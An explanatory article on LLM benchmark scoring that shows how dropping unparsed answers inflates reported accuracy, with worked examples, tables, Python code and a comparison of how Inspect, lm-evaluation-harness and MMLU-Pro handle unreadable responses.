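# How dropping unparsed answers inflates the measured accuracy of reasoning models

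## How a written answer becomes an accuracy figure

A language model's accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly. Researchers measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and the resulting percentages appear in model announcements, leaderboards and research papers. The model replies in text, often at length, so software has to find the answer in that text before accuracy can be calculated. Sometimes the software can't find one. If the evaluator then leaves that response out of the calculation, the reported accuracy covers only the responses the software could read, which are often responses to easier questions.

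This matters particularly for reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. In its developer guide, OpenAI says this working can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words). Even simple questions can lead to long working. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions that most people can answer, and the average length of the working ranged from 204 tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra to 13,775 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The comparison is rough because providers count tokens differently.

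A response consists of a long stretch of working, usually but not always followed by an answer. Some developers hide the working from users, while many openly available models print it in the same text as the answer. Kelly and colleagues remove the working before grading. The working contains many numbers that are not the answer.

### From response to score

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write the procedure for multiple-choice questions as a set of formulas. It has four steps:

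1. Generate. The model receives question *i* and writes a text, tᵢ.
2. Parse. A parser, meaning the code or model that pulls a final answer out of a written response, turns tᵢ into a single label or number, ĉᵢ.
3. Compare. The software checks ĉᵢ against the key, aᵢ, and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. Average. The software adds up the ones and divides by the number of questions, N.

Their simplest parser is a list of 18 text patterns, such as "Answer:" followed by a capital letter. The software tries the patterns in order, takes the first match, and returns an empty result if none fits. An empty result never equals the answer key, so under their formula it scores 0 and N remains the full number of questions. If an evaluator deletes the empty results before the last step, N is smaller and the accuracy figure changes.

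Parsing and comparison can fail separately. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A parser that expects "Answer: X" may find nothing in "The answer is X", and a comparison may treat "2.00" and "2$" as different although both mean two dollars. The paper also reports how much each step lowered measured accuracy when parsing relied on simple text patterns. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 percentage points on open-ended mathematics, 29.0 of them in parsing. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about a given passage, almost all of them in the comparison. Only parsing failures can drop out of the accuracy calculation, because a response that fails in the comparison is counted as wrong.

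Suppose the question is how many pencils a shop has sold, net of returns, if it sells 12 boxes of 18 pencils and customers bring back 30 pencils. The correct answer is 186. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with "Final answer:" and a number, and the parser looks for digits after those words.

| How the response ends | What the parser returns | What a careful reader finds |
|---|---|---|
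| "216 sold, 30 returned. Final answer: 186" | 186 | 186, right |
| "…which leaves one hundred and eighty-six pencils sold." | nothing | 186, right |
| "12 × 18 = 216. But were the 30 returns from an earlier sale? Let me reread the" | nothing | no final answer |

An evaluator who scores both empty results as wrong reports an accuracy of one in three. Someone who reads all three responses finds that two are right. An evaluator who drops the empty results reports 100%, because the one remaining response is right.

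### Five ways to miss a point

A response can fail to earn its point for reasons that have little to do with one another.

A response usually fails because its final answer, as read by the parser, does not match the key. Kelly and colleagues counted 5,823 failures in 58,752 responses from frontier models to easy questions, and 95% of the failures were wrong answers of this kind. Another 3% were refusals, 2% were truncations (the response hit the limit on generated tokens before giving an answer) and 0.1% were errors in the evaluation software. By that count, fewer than one response in 200 ended without an answer. However, the grader also marked responses as wrong when the model declined to give any definite answer, and these made up about 4% of the "wrong answers".

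A missed answer is a final answer that appears in the text but that the parser failed to read, such as a number of pencils spelled out in words. The parser's failure to read it doesn't show whether it is right or wrong.

An answer is absent when the response never commits to one, and a better parser would not help. The 216 in the unfinished pencil calculation is an intermediate step, and a parser that extracted it would credit the model with an answer it never gave. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked its parser by hand on 100 outputs per model and counted an empty result as a success whenever the model had chosen no option, so a parser could be perfect by that standard and still return nothing for half of the responses.

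A deliberate refusal also leaves the response without a final answer, so it counts here as an absent answer, but evaluators often have reason to track it separately. A refusal can mean that the provider's safety filter blocked the response, as in Kelly and colleagues, or that the model replied "I don't know", as in *REIN* (2026), which presents a method for training models to admit ignorance. *REIN* sorts every response into one of three classes: a substantive answer, an explicit "I don't know", or an invalid output. It considers only the final-answer part of the text, so a response that expresses doubt in the working and then gives a number counts as a substantive answer.

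Finally, the grading software can fail. The code may crash, or a second language model used as the grader may return an unreadable verdict. *Scoring Policy*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute's evaluation program, Inspect, handles these failures. It gives an example with four responses, of which one is right, one is wrong, one caused an error in the scoring code, and one received an unreadable verdict from the grader. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it divides by only the two responses that received a readable verdict. That seems reasonable, since neither failure is much evidence about the model being tested. Excluding a response is much harder to justify when the unreadable text came from the tested model.

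### Coverage and three kinds of accuracy

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 responses, the parser extracts a number from 600, and 480 of those numbers are correct. A person checks the other 400 and finds that 250 contain an answer the parser missed, of which 120 are correct, and 150 contain no final answer. For simplicity, this example assumes that the parser extracted all 600 numbers correctly and that the grading software never failed.

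| | Responses | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed | 600 | 480 |
| Unparsed, answer missed | 250 | 120 |
| Unparsed, answer absent | 150 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 |

Four figures describe this run:

- Coverage, C, is the share of all responses from which the parser obtained a usable answer. Here it is 600/1,000, or 60%.
- Conditional accuracy, Q, is the share of correct answers among the parsed responses only: 480/600, or 80%.
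- Overall accuracy, A, is the number of correct parsed answers divided by all responses, so that every unparsed response counts as wrong: 480/1,000, or 48%.
- Full-reading accuracy, R, is the accuracy that a careful reader would find by reading every response, with absent answers counting as wrong: (480 + 120)/1,000, or 60%.

(C and R both come to 60% here by coincidence. They measure different things.)

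Coverage, conditional accuracy and overall accuracy are tied together by a simple identity:

A = correct parsed / all = (parsed / all) × (correct parsed / parsed) = C × Q

The number of parsed responses appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. In the example, 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (Kim and Choi, 2026) uses the same three letters for models that answer questions about images. When Kim and Choi asked one of these models, Nemotron, to reason before answering a set of 400 questions, its coverage was 73.5% and its conditional accuracy 74.1%, which multiply to the overall accuracy they report, 54.5%. *REIN* uses the same identity but calls Q selective accuracy and A effective accuracy. It also covers the case where a model gives no substantive answers, in which A is zero and Q is undefined because its denominator is zero.

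We can therefore infer very little about A from Q alone. If Q is 80%, A is 80% when the parser reads every response, but 8% when it reads only a tenth of them. Q can even rise while A falls. *REIN* reports that the instruction-tuned version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered every question on the MATH benchmark and got 49.8% right. When the prompt offered "I don't know" as a possible reply, the model answered only 71.5% of the questions. It got 54.1% of those right, but only 38.7% of the whole set. As *REIN* points out, a model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions simply by refusing many of the difficult ones. A parser that fails mostly on difficult questions would raise Q in the same way, without any deliberate refusal by the model.

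Full-reading accuracy can't be calculated from C and Q alone, because it depends on what is in the 400 responses that the parser could not read. Somebody has to read them. Molfese and colleagues had four annotators label 1,000 responses, each with a letter from A to D or the tag "[No valid answer]". When annotators used the tag, they had to give a reason: conflicting answers, a letter that did not match the option written beside it, a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a response that ran past its length limit. On the 200 responses that all four annotators read, their average Cohen's kappa was 98.5, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

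So careful readers can agree on R, at least if they share a set of rules, but the choice of rules affects the result. For an output such as "Answer: C. bank", where "bank" is option B, these annotators recorded no valid answer, while a more generous reader might have recorded B.

### Which figure gets the name

An author could truthfully report the model's accuracy on the 1,000 responses above as 80% (Q), 48% (A) or 60% (R). The reader needs the denominator to tell which one it is. If the denominator is 600, the figure is Q. If it is 1,000, the figure is A when a parser read the answers and R when a careful reader did.

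Published papers differ on this. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, reports a strict version of A that counts refusals, unreadable answers and even server errors as incorrect. Kelly and colleagues come closer to R, since their grader is a language model that reads the whole visible response instead of searching for a pattern. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unparsed responses out, so its accuracy is Q. The paper justifies the exclusion by arguing that these failures are faults of the model and not limitations of the parser, but a response that fails through the model's fault would more naturally be counted as wrong. Also, 31% of the failures inspected in the paper were answers that were missed because they were buried in thousands of tokens without a clear marker.

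Often the choice makes no practical difference. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also excludes unparsed responses, but only 71 of its 102,048 responses were unparsed, so Q and A differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the whole dataset. Elsewhere the difference depends on the model. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, the parser failed on 9 of 38,377 documents for gpt-oss-20b and on 2,771 for Mistral 7B. Removing the unparsed responses raised Mistral's accuracy by roughly three points. The paper's main results count these responses as errors, which it acknowledges mixes skill at classification with skill at following instructions. This is a fair objection to A, which counts every answer the parser missed as wrong.

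Denominators can vary even between rows of the same table. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) evaluated 37 models on questions from a very difficult exam and treated unparsed responses as missing data. One model had no valid responses. The other 36 had valid responses to between 50% and 100% of the questions, and the main analysis included only the 29 models with at least 95%.

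*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) reports both the score for parsed outputs and the score for all outputs, with unparsed ones counted as zero, wherever the parser could read less than 90% of the outputs. These scores are average points per item, but the same multiplication applies. On one task, the parser could read 17% of the outputs from a model called AffectGPT. The average score was 27.38 for those outputs and 4.64 for all outputs. The paper uses 4.64 in its main results.

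## Why reasoning models leave some responses without a readable number

In the running example, the parser returned nothing for 400 of the 1,000 responses. These failures have several unrelated causes, and fixing one does nothing for the rest. For instance, a higher token limit lets a long calculation finish, but it won't help a parser that can't read "one hundred and eighty-six".

### The response hits the token limit

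Truncation, as in the pencil response that broke off at "Let me reread the", depends on a token limit that the evaluator usually sets.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, changing only the limit. The model's separate reasoning mode was apparently off, so its working was short.

| Token limit | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
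|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

When the token limit was high enough, responses averaged about 290 tokens, which is why nearly all of the change occurs between limits of 128 and 512 tokens. Most failures at the low limits were caused by the limit rather than the model's ability. When Verma raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 of the questions, 197 wrong results became right and no right results became wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven answers in the full set.

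In the row for 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses finished, but 51.55% were scored as correct. Even if every finished response was right, at least about 140 of the correct ones must have hit the limit. Some of these had probably already stated the answer and were adding a closing remark. In others, the extraction rule may have picked up an intermediate number that happened to equal the correct answer. Truncated responses can therefore still be parsed, and an evaluator who discards all of them will lose some readable answers.

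Where the token limit is short, though, truncation can account for nearly all of the unparsed responses. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) put 1,023 mathematics questions to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 128 times each. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, answer extraction failed on 9.77% of the responses, almost always because the response was truncated. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, it failed on 3.29%. In a similar test of a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 79.44% of responses were unparseable, which Chakma and colleagues attribute mainly to the limit. Both models are small and from an older generation, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

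Reasoning models need many more tokens, and even a generous limit may not be enough. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, allowed four small reasoning models 32,768 tokens for the prompt and response together. Qwen3-8B still failed to complete its reasoning on 27.0% of 256 chemistry questions. The paper's figures imply that none of those incomplete responses earned a point, since 73.0% of the responses had complete reasoning and 39.6% of those were right, which multiplies to the overall accuracy of 28.9%.

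### The model stops early

A response can also end well before the length limit without giving an answer. A model ends its response by generating a special end marker, and sometimes it does so in the middle of its reasoning.

Twist and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B often left its reasoning incomplete after they trained it further on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training answers included explanations but no separate reasoning section. The share of GSM8K questions on which the model left its reasoning incomplete rose from 0.4% before this training to 55.1% after it, although only 0.4% of its responses then reached the token limit. When they added reasoning written by GPT-5-mini to the training answers, 78.9% of the GSM8K responses were incomplete, and none reached the limit.

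On the chemistry questions, the first of these two retrained versions left 41.8% of its responses incomplete, nearly all because they ran out of tokens. So the same model can fail for different reasons on different benchmarks. A higher token limit might let some of the chemistry responses finish, but it would not help on GSM8K. The other three models in the study did not develop this behavior, so it is probably uncommon in models as released by their developers.

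### The answer stays in the working

A model might work out that 216 − 30 = 186 in its reasoning, close the reasoning section, and then write only "That is how many pencils the shop sold." A parser that searches only the text after the reasoning would return nothing, even though the reasoning contains the answer.

The rate at which this happens is hard to measure precisely, because telling a final answer from an intermediate step takes careful reading. One of Verma's runs gives a rough idea. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, every response ran out of tokens during the reasoning, yet 8.4% were scored as correct. The extracted numbers must therefore have come from the reasoning. Some were presumably answers the model had already reached and others were lucky matches, so 8.4% is an upper bound on how often the extraction rule found a right answer the model had reached,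 not an estimate. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* offers the closest thing to a direct count, attributing 31% of failures to answers buried in long text.

The retrained Olmo-3-7B may have produced many more correct answers that were not counted. When it completed its reasoning on GSM8K, it was right 92.2% of the time, and before the retraining it had answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, so at least some of its incomplete responses probably contained the right number. Those responses earned no points, but Twist and colleagues avoid claiming that the reasoning in them was wrong.

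### Several numbers, or a hedge

The model may write "216, or 186 if you take off the returns", or "somewhere between 180 and 190". A strict parser returns nothing for either. A looser parser returns one of the numbers, which may not be the model's answer.

The second outcome is probably more common when a response contains a lot of arithmetic. Verma generated one set of GSM8K responses and scored the same text with three extraction rules. A rule that took the last number in the response found 1,192 correct answers. A rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is", or for an equals sign near the end, found only 720, because in some responses it selected a number from the middle of the calculation. Such a response counts as a wrong answer in the accuracy calculation but does not lower coverage, so coverage alone won't reveal the problem.

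Some answers are unclear even to people. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared 3,212 human judgements of correctness with those of a language-model grader and found 80 disagreements. They attribute about a third of these to answers that a reader could reasonably mark either way, and another 22% to long responses with several intermediate results or partial answers. These two groups make up roughly 44 responses, or 1.4% of the total. The true share of ambiguous answers may well be higher, since the person and the grader will often have agreed on an ambiguous answer by chance.

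All of these questions had a definite answer. Ranges and hedges are probably more common when the model is asked for an estimate or for its confidence.

### Units, words and markup

A model can reach one answer but write it in a form the parser does not accept, such as "186 pencils", "186.0", the number in words, or the number inside a LaTeX box, which is mathematical markup that many prompts ask for. Verma's strictest rule accepted a number only after a row of four hash signs. It found 33 fewer correct answers in 1,319 responses than the last-number rule did.

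The share of unreadable responses can be much larger. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and used a parser that looked for those words. On the MATH benchmark, the parser failed on 92.1% of responses from Llama-3 70B but only 18.5% from Llama-3 8B. Running out of tokens seems unlikely to explain this fivefold difference alone.

Their figures allow a rough check. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, the parser failed on about 65% of Llama-3 70B's responses, which lowered its score by the 29.0 percentage points mentioned earlier. A parsing failure lowers the score only if the response contained a right answer, so about 45% of the unparsed responses must have contained one. For Qwen-3 32B, the parser failed on about 20% of responses and the score fell by 2.6 points, so the same calculation gives 13%. An evaluator could not tell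 from the failure rate alone that Llama-3 70B's unparsed responses were often right answers in the wrong format, while Qwen-3 32B's were usually wrong or incomplete.

A model can be good at solving problems but poor at following format instructions. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on problems about graphs (networks of points and connections). The reasoning model QwQ-32B came third on the hard problems, well ahead of GPT-4o. Yet it had the lowest instruction-following rating of the eight on Text Arena, a public leaderboard. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which came last on the hard problems, was rated higher.

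### Empty output

Sometimes the evaluator receives no text at all. With reasoning models, this is often caused by truncation, though it may look like a technical fault. If the model uses up its tokens on reasoning that the provider hides, the evaluator sees nothing. In Verma's run with the reasoning mode on, the average answer was zero tokens long, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have seen only blanks.

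The token count helps show why a response is blank. If the model used thousands of tokens, it probably reached its token limit while still reasoning. A count of zero suggests that the request failed or a safety filter blocked it.

An empty reasoning section, unlike an unfinished one, may still be followed by an answer. After one form of retraining on chemistry, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning section empty on every chemistry question, and its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 54.1%. Much of that gain presumably came from learning the material, but the model also could no longer fail a question by leaving its reasoning unfinished, as it had on 27.0% of the questions before retraining.

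### Failure tends to follow difficulty

Unparsed responses usually aren't spread evenly over the questions. If they were, losing them would make the accuracy figure less precise but wouldn't bias it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report how often their parser failed for each model on each benchmark, so we can compare easy and hard questions of the same kind. ARC-Easy is a school-level multiple-choice science test, and GPQA is a graduate-level one. GSM8K and AIME both test mathematics, and AIME is the harder of the two, a competition for strong high-school students.

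| Model | ARC-Easy | GPQA | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0.1% | 16.5% | 1.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3% | 25.2% | 1.2% | 53.3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0% | 51.1% | 1.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 83.3% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7% | 83.0% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
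| SmolLM-2 0.135B | 98.4% | 97.8% | 40.6% | 70.0% |

The parser failed on less than 1% of ARC-Easy responses for 29 of the 36 models. For 20 of those 29, it failed on more than 5% of GPQA responses. In mathematics there are no exceptions: all 36 models had a higher failure rate on AIME than on GSM8K. (AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each one moves the rate by 3.3 points.)

The last three rows of the table include the exceptions on the science tests. Qwen-3 0.6B almost always wrote the required words on multiple-choice questions, whatever their difficulty. Its scores were still unreliable, because the text after those words often failed to match the key even when the answer was right. On ARC-Easy, this lowered its score by 43.3 points. SmolLM-2 0.135B failed on about 98% of the questions in every multiple-choice benchmark, so difficulty could make little difference. EuroLLM 1.7B failed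 more often on the easy science test than on the hard one. For very small models, the failure rate seems to reflect whether the model can follow the format at all.

Harder questions probably produce more failures because they need longer working, so more responses hit the token limit, which was only 2,048 in this study. Chakma and colleagues also note that their short limit affected hard questions more than easy ones. Judging by figures from Twist and colleagues, the pattern seems to persist at a limit of 32,768 tokens. The next table shows three of their reasoning models before any retraining. The first figure in each cell is the share of responses with incomplete reasoning, and the second is the accuracy on the rest. EvalPlus is a programming benchmark.

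| Model | GSM8K | EvalPlus | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% / 96.8% | 6.2% / 70.0% | 27.0% / 39.6% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.0% / 94.5% | 10.2% / 75.2% | 27.0% / 46.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.4% / 96.9% | 0.8% / 74.8% | 16.4% / 28.5% |

The second figure matters because incomplete responses score zero, which lowers overall accuracy wherever more responses are incomplete, even if the questions are equally hard. Accuracy on the completed responses avoids this problem and puts the benchmarks in the same order. The fourth model, Llama-R1-8B, is an exception because it always completed its reasoning on all three benchmarks. The retrained Olmo-3-7B is another, because it broke off more often on GSM8K than on the much harder chemistry questions. Early stopping seems to depend more on how the model was trained than on how much reasoning a question needs.

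Harder questions may also have answers in less standard formats. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, while MATH answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, which a parser looking for digits can easily miss. But this can't explain the gaps in the first table, because AIME answers are whole numbers too and both science tests ask for a letter.

Hedging is a more plausible additional cause, since a model that hasn't settled on an answer may be less likely to end with a clean final line, but there is little direct measurement of this. The GPQA figures do show that truncation before the answer can't explain every unparsed response. The parser could not read 51.1% of OLMo-3 32B's responses, and these failures lowered its score by 22.3 points, so more than two in five of the unparsed responses contained the right answer. It is therefore not safe to assume that an unparsed response to a hard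 question is wrong, even though it is more likely to be wrong than a parsed response to an easy one.

Even capable reasoning models can be much less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones. Xu and colleagues divide their graph problems into an easy and a hard subset, mostly by how densely the points are connected. Accuracy fell from 98.7% on the easy subset to 75.1% on the hard one for o3-mini, from 96.3% to 64.1% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 85.6% to 38.5% for QwQ-32B. These figures are accuracies, not parsing rates, but they indicate how much easier a test would become if the parser failed mainly on answers to the hard problems.

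Current frontier models fail less often, at least on easy material. Kelly and colleagues found a failure rate of fewer than one in 200 on elementary questions, where we would expect the fewest failures given the pattern above. We can therefore infer little from this rate about how often the same models would fail on a difficult exam.

In the running example, suppose that 500 questions are easy and 500 are hard, and that 420 of the 600 parsed responses answer easy questions and 180 answer hard ones. Coverage is then 84% on easy questions and 36% on hard ones. Easy questions make up half of the test but 70% of the responses used to compute the 80% conditional accuracy.

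## What evaluation code does with a response it cannot read

The accuracy in the running example is 80% or 48%, depending on how the software handles the 400 empty results. Often nobody chooses how to handle them, and the result depends on the default behavior of a routine that saves data, converts text to numbers or takes an average.

### Where a response can disappear

A script that doesn't save a response loses it before scoring begins. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how winning or losing small sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and to choose between gambles and sure amounts. Their software saved the text of every response that yielded a value and nothing from the others. The main dataset is therefore missing 33 ratings and 39 choices, and the saved data don't show which were parsing failures and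 which were failed requests. The design called for 33,600 ratings and 37,800 choices, so about one value in a thousand is missing, which is too few to matter. Llama-3.1-405B, an older model they ran separately, was limited to 20 tokens per reply, and 174 of its 4,800 ratings (3.6%) are missing.

If evaluators save the text of responses, they can parse it again. Marks and Vollberg did this for about 93,000 ratings and found that their rule of taking the last number had misread 25 of Grok 4.3's 2,400 ratings in one condition. The model had sometimes given its rating before explaining it, so the rule took a number from the explanation. Fourteen of the 25 wrong values lay between −50 and +50, so a check for impossible ratings would have missed them. Marks and Vollberg corrected all 25 from the saved text, but they could not correct errors in responses they had not kept.

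A script can also lose many values at once. In one condition of the same study, a model rated 40 outcomes in a single numbered list, and the software discarded any partly numbered list of the wrong length. This rule was sound, because a skipped entry could shift every later rating to the wrong outcome, but it means that a single omission can lose all the ratings in the list.

If the script does save the response, the next risk is the value the parser returns when it finds no answer. The following Python code scores the running example, where `responses` holds the 1,000 texts, each with its correct answer.

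```python
import re
import pandas as pd

def score(text, key):
    match = re.search(r"Final answer:\s*(-?\d+)", text)
    if match is None:
        return None
    return float(int(match.group(1)) == key)

scores = pd.Series([score(text, key) for text, key in responses])
print(scores.mean())              # 0.8
```

The search finds no match in 400 responses, and for each of these the function returns `None`, Python's empty value. The data library pandas then converts each `None` to NaN ("not a number"), its marker for a missing numeric value. By default, the pandas `mean` function skips NaN values and divides by 600, the number of values that remain. Each step is normal behavior for the tool involved, and none produces a warning.

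To get 48%, the evaluator changes the last line:

```python
print(scores.fillna(0).mean())    # 0.48
```

Returning `0.0` instead of `None` would give the same figure, but it would make unparsed responses indistinguishable from wrong answers in the data.

Other tools make the problem easier to notice. Python's built-in `sum` raises an error if a value is `None`, and `mean` in the numerical library NumPy returns NaN if the array contains NaN. But NumPy also has `nanmean`, which skips NaN values. An evaluator who gets NaN instead of a percentage may well switch to `nanmean`, which gives 80% again.

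### Repeated runs

Evaluators often put each question to a model several times, and a response can be lost when they combine the results. The evaluation program Inspect calls each repeat an epoch. UK AISI describes a question with two repeats, one right and the other without a verdict. By default, Inspect averages the verdicts it has, so the question scores 1.0. It counts scored and unscored questions after averaging, so the summary shows one scored question and no unscored ones. Only the records of the individual repeats show that a verdict is missing.

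Inspect can exclude a question even when every response to it has been scored. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes an optional majority rule that leaves a question unscored unless more than half of its repeats received the same score. A question that the model answered correctly twice and incorrectly twice, for example, has no majority. Inspect excludes unscored results from its metrics, so the accuracy would then cover only the questions that the model answered more consistently.

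Combining responses can also lower the model's score. Suppose an evaluator takes the most common answer from eight responses to the pencil question. The parser fails on three responses, two give the correct answer, 186, and the other three each give a different wrong number. If the parser returns an empty string for each failure, the empty string is the most common "answer", and the question scores zero. If the evaluator had removed the empty strings before the vote, 186 would have won.

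### lm-evaluation-harness and MMLU-Pro

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, as the de facto community standard, and notes that the program still finds final answers with simple patterns, such as "Answer: X" or the last capital letter in the text.

The worked example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Metrics & Filters* keeps unparsed responses in the denominator. A filter, which is the program's name for a step that processes responses before scoring, looks for digits and returns an empty string if there are none. The scoring function tries to convert the empty string to a number, fails, and returns 0.0. A simple mean then divides by the number of questions. Code written this way would report 48% for the running example, provided that it extracted the same 600 numbers. (The filter would need changing first.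 It takes the first run of digits in the response, which in "216 sold, 30 returned. Final answer: 186" is 216.)

The program also raises an error if a filter deletes responses. A filter receives one entry per question and must return the same number. The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* matches the returned entries to the questions with Python's `zip` function in strict mode, which raises an error if the two lists differ in length. Without strict mode, `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list. If a filter deleted the third response, question 3 would be paired with the response to question 4, every later question would be off by one, and the last question would have no response. The check applies only to filters, so a custom averaging function could still drop the empty results.

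lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* describes a default for repeated runs that scores only the first response to each question. An unparsed first response therefore earns no point, even if all the later ones are readable and right. Evaluators can choose a majority vote instead. An example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* generates 64 responses to each GSM8K question, extracts a number from each, and takes the most common result. If the extraction step returned empty strings, as the digit filter does, this example could have the same problem as the eight pencil responses.

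The evaluation software for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, first searches a response for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both searches fail, it picks one of the options at random. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *MMLU-Pro* that this ensures an answer for every question in every evaluation.

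A random pick from *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*, so the expected score is C × Q + (1 − C)/*k*. If the questions in the running example had ten options each, about 40 of the 400 unparsed responses would be marked correct by chance, and the reported accuracy would be about 52%. MMLU-Pro questions have 9.47 options on average, so a model whose answers never matched either pattern would still score about 11%. For comparison, the lowest score that Wang and colleagues list is 15.9%, for Gemma-2B, an early small model.

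### Exclude, count as wrong, guess, retry or stop

These are the main options for an evaluator who does choose a policy, applied to the running example:

| Policy | Effect on the 400 unparsed responses | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | They leave the calculation | 80% |
| Count as wrong | Each scores 0 | 48% |
| Guess at random (ten options) | About 40 score 1 by chance | about 52% |
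| Retry, then count as wrong | Some get a readable second response | 48% or more |
| Stop the run | The evaluator has to deal with them | none yet |

Exclusion makes sense when the failure has nothing to do with the tested model, as with a lost network connection. It can also be the only reasonable option when there is no right answer. Marks and Vollberg could not have counted a missing rating as wrong, and filling in 0 would have recorded a neutral feeling the model never reported. Default values for missing confidence ratings have the same drawback. On a test with an answer key, however, excluding unparsed responses amounts to assuming they would have been right as often as the parsed ones. In the running example, this credits the model with 320 right answers among the 400 unparsed responses, when a careful reader finds 120.

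Counting unparsed responses as wrong is simple and keeps the denominator the same for every model. The policy gives the right result when a response contains no answer, because a user who needs a number can't use a response without one. But when the parser misses an answer that is there, the model can lose points it earned, as it does with 120 points in the running example. The policy also rewards models for writing in a style that the parser can read. *xFinder* (2024), which presents an alternative method of answer extraction, warns that some models may adjust their responses to fit formats that simple patterns can match.

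The case for a random guess is that it treats every model like a student who answers every question on a multiple-choice exam, guessing where necessary. A model that can't follow the format then scores at chance level instead of zero. But the guesses add noise, as well as points that reflect nothing about the model. With 400 guesses among ten options, the score would typically move by about 0.6 percentage points between runs, even with identical responses. Guessing also assigns a letter to every response, so nobody can calculate the coverage later unless the software records which letters it picked at random.

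Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault, but it is harder to defend when the model itself failed. If a second request produces readable answers to 150 of the 400 questions whose first responses were unreadable, and 60 of those answers are right, accuracy rises from 48% to 54%. However, the model gets no second attempt at the 120 questions where it gave a readable wrong answer, so retrying favors models that produce more unreadable responses. The comparison is fairer if the evaluator scores first attempts and reports the results of retries separately.

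Stopping the run is the only policy that makes the problem impossible to overlook. It suits faults in the evaluation itself, such as an answer key the software can't read. But it is impractical for format failures, because even a good reasoning model will probably produce a few in a long test.

### Inspect's rules

Inspect combines several of these policies, depending mainly on what failed. If the tested model's answer is unreadable, Inspect counts the response as wrong. If a grader model's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the response out of the calculation. If the scoring code breaks, Inspect records an error and, by default, stops the run.

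According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect's built-in `pattern` and `answer` scorers return "incorrect" when the tested model's response lacks the required pattern. They record the reason as `invalid_response_format`, or as `no_response` if the response is blank. Either way, the response contributes 0.0 to the default metrics. In *Custom Scorers*, UK AISI likewise asks people who write their own scoring code to return a verdict when a response doesn't follow the required format, and to raise an error only when execution fails.

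A separate label, "no answer", covers responses that contain nothing to grade, such as blanks and detected refusals, and also counts as zero. When Inspect averages repeats, it converts this label to 0.0 before calculating the metrics, so a metric that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers has to use scores that still have the label. The combined score can also lose the recorded reasons if they differ between repeats.

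The earlier example with an accuracy of 0.5 (one right response, one wrong, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict) depends on several of these settings. By default, Inspect would have stopped at the scoring error, so the evaluator must have set it to continue. The summary then lists two scored responses and one unscored response. It omits the scoring error, which appears only in that response's own record.

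The accuracy in the example would change to 1/3 if the fourth response were an unreadable answer from the tested model, because it would count as wrong. In another variation, from UK AISI, the third response fails while the model is still working on the question. With the `score_on_error` setting, Inspect scores whatever the model had produced by then. If that partial work is wrong, the accuracy is again 1/3.

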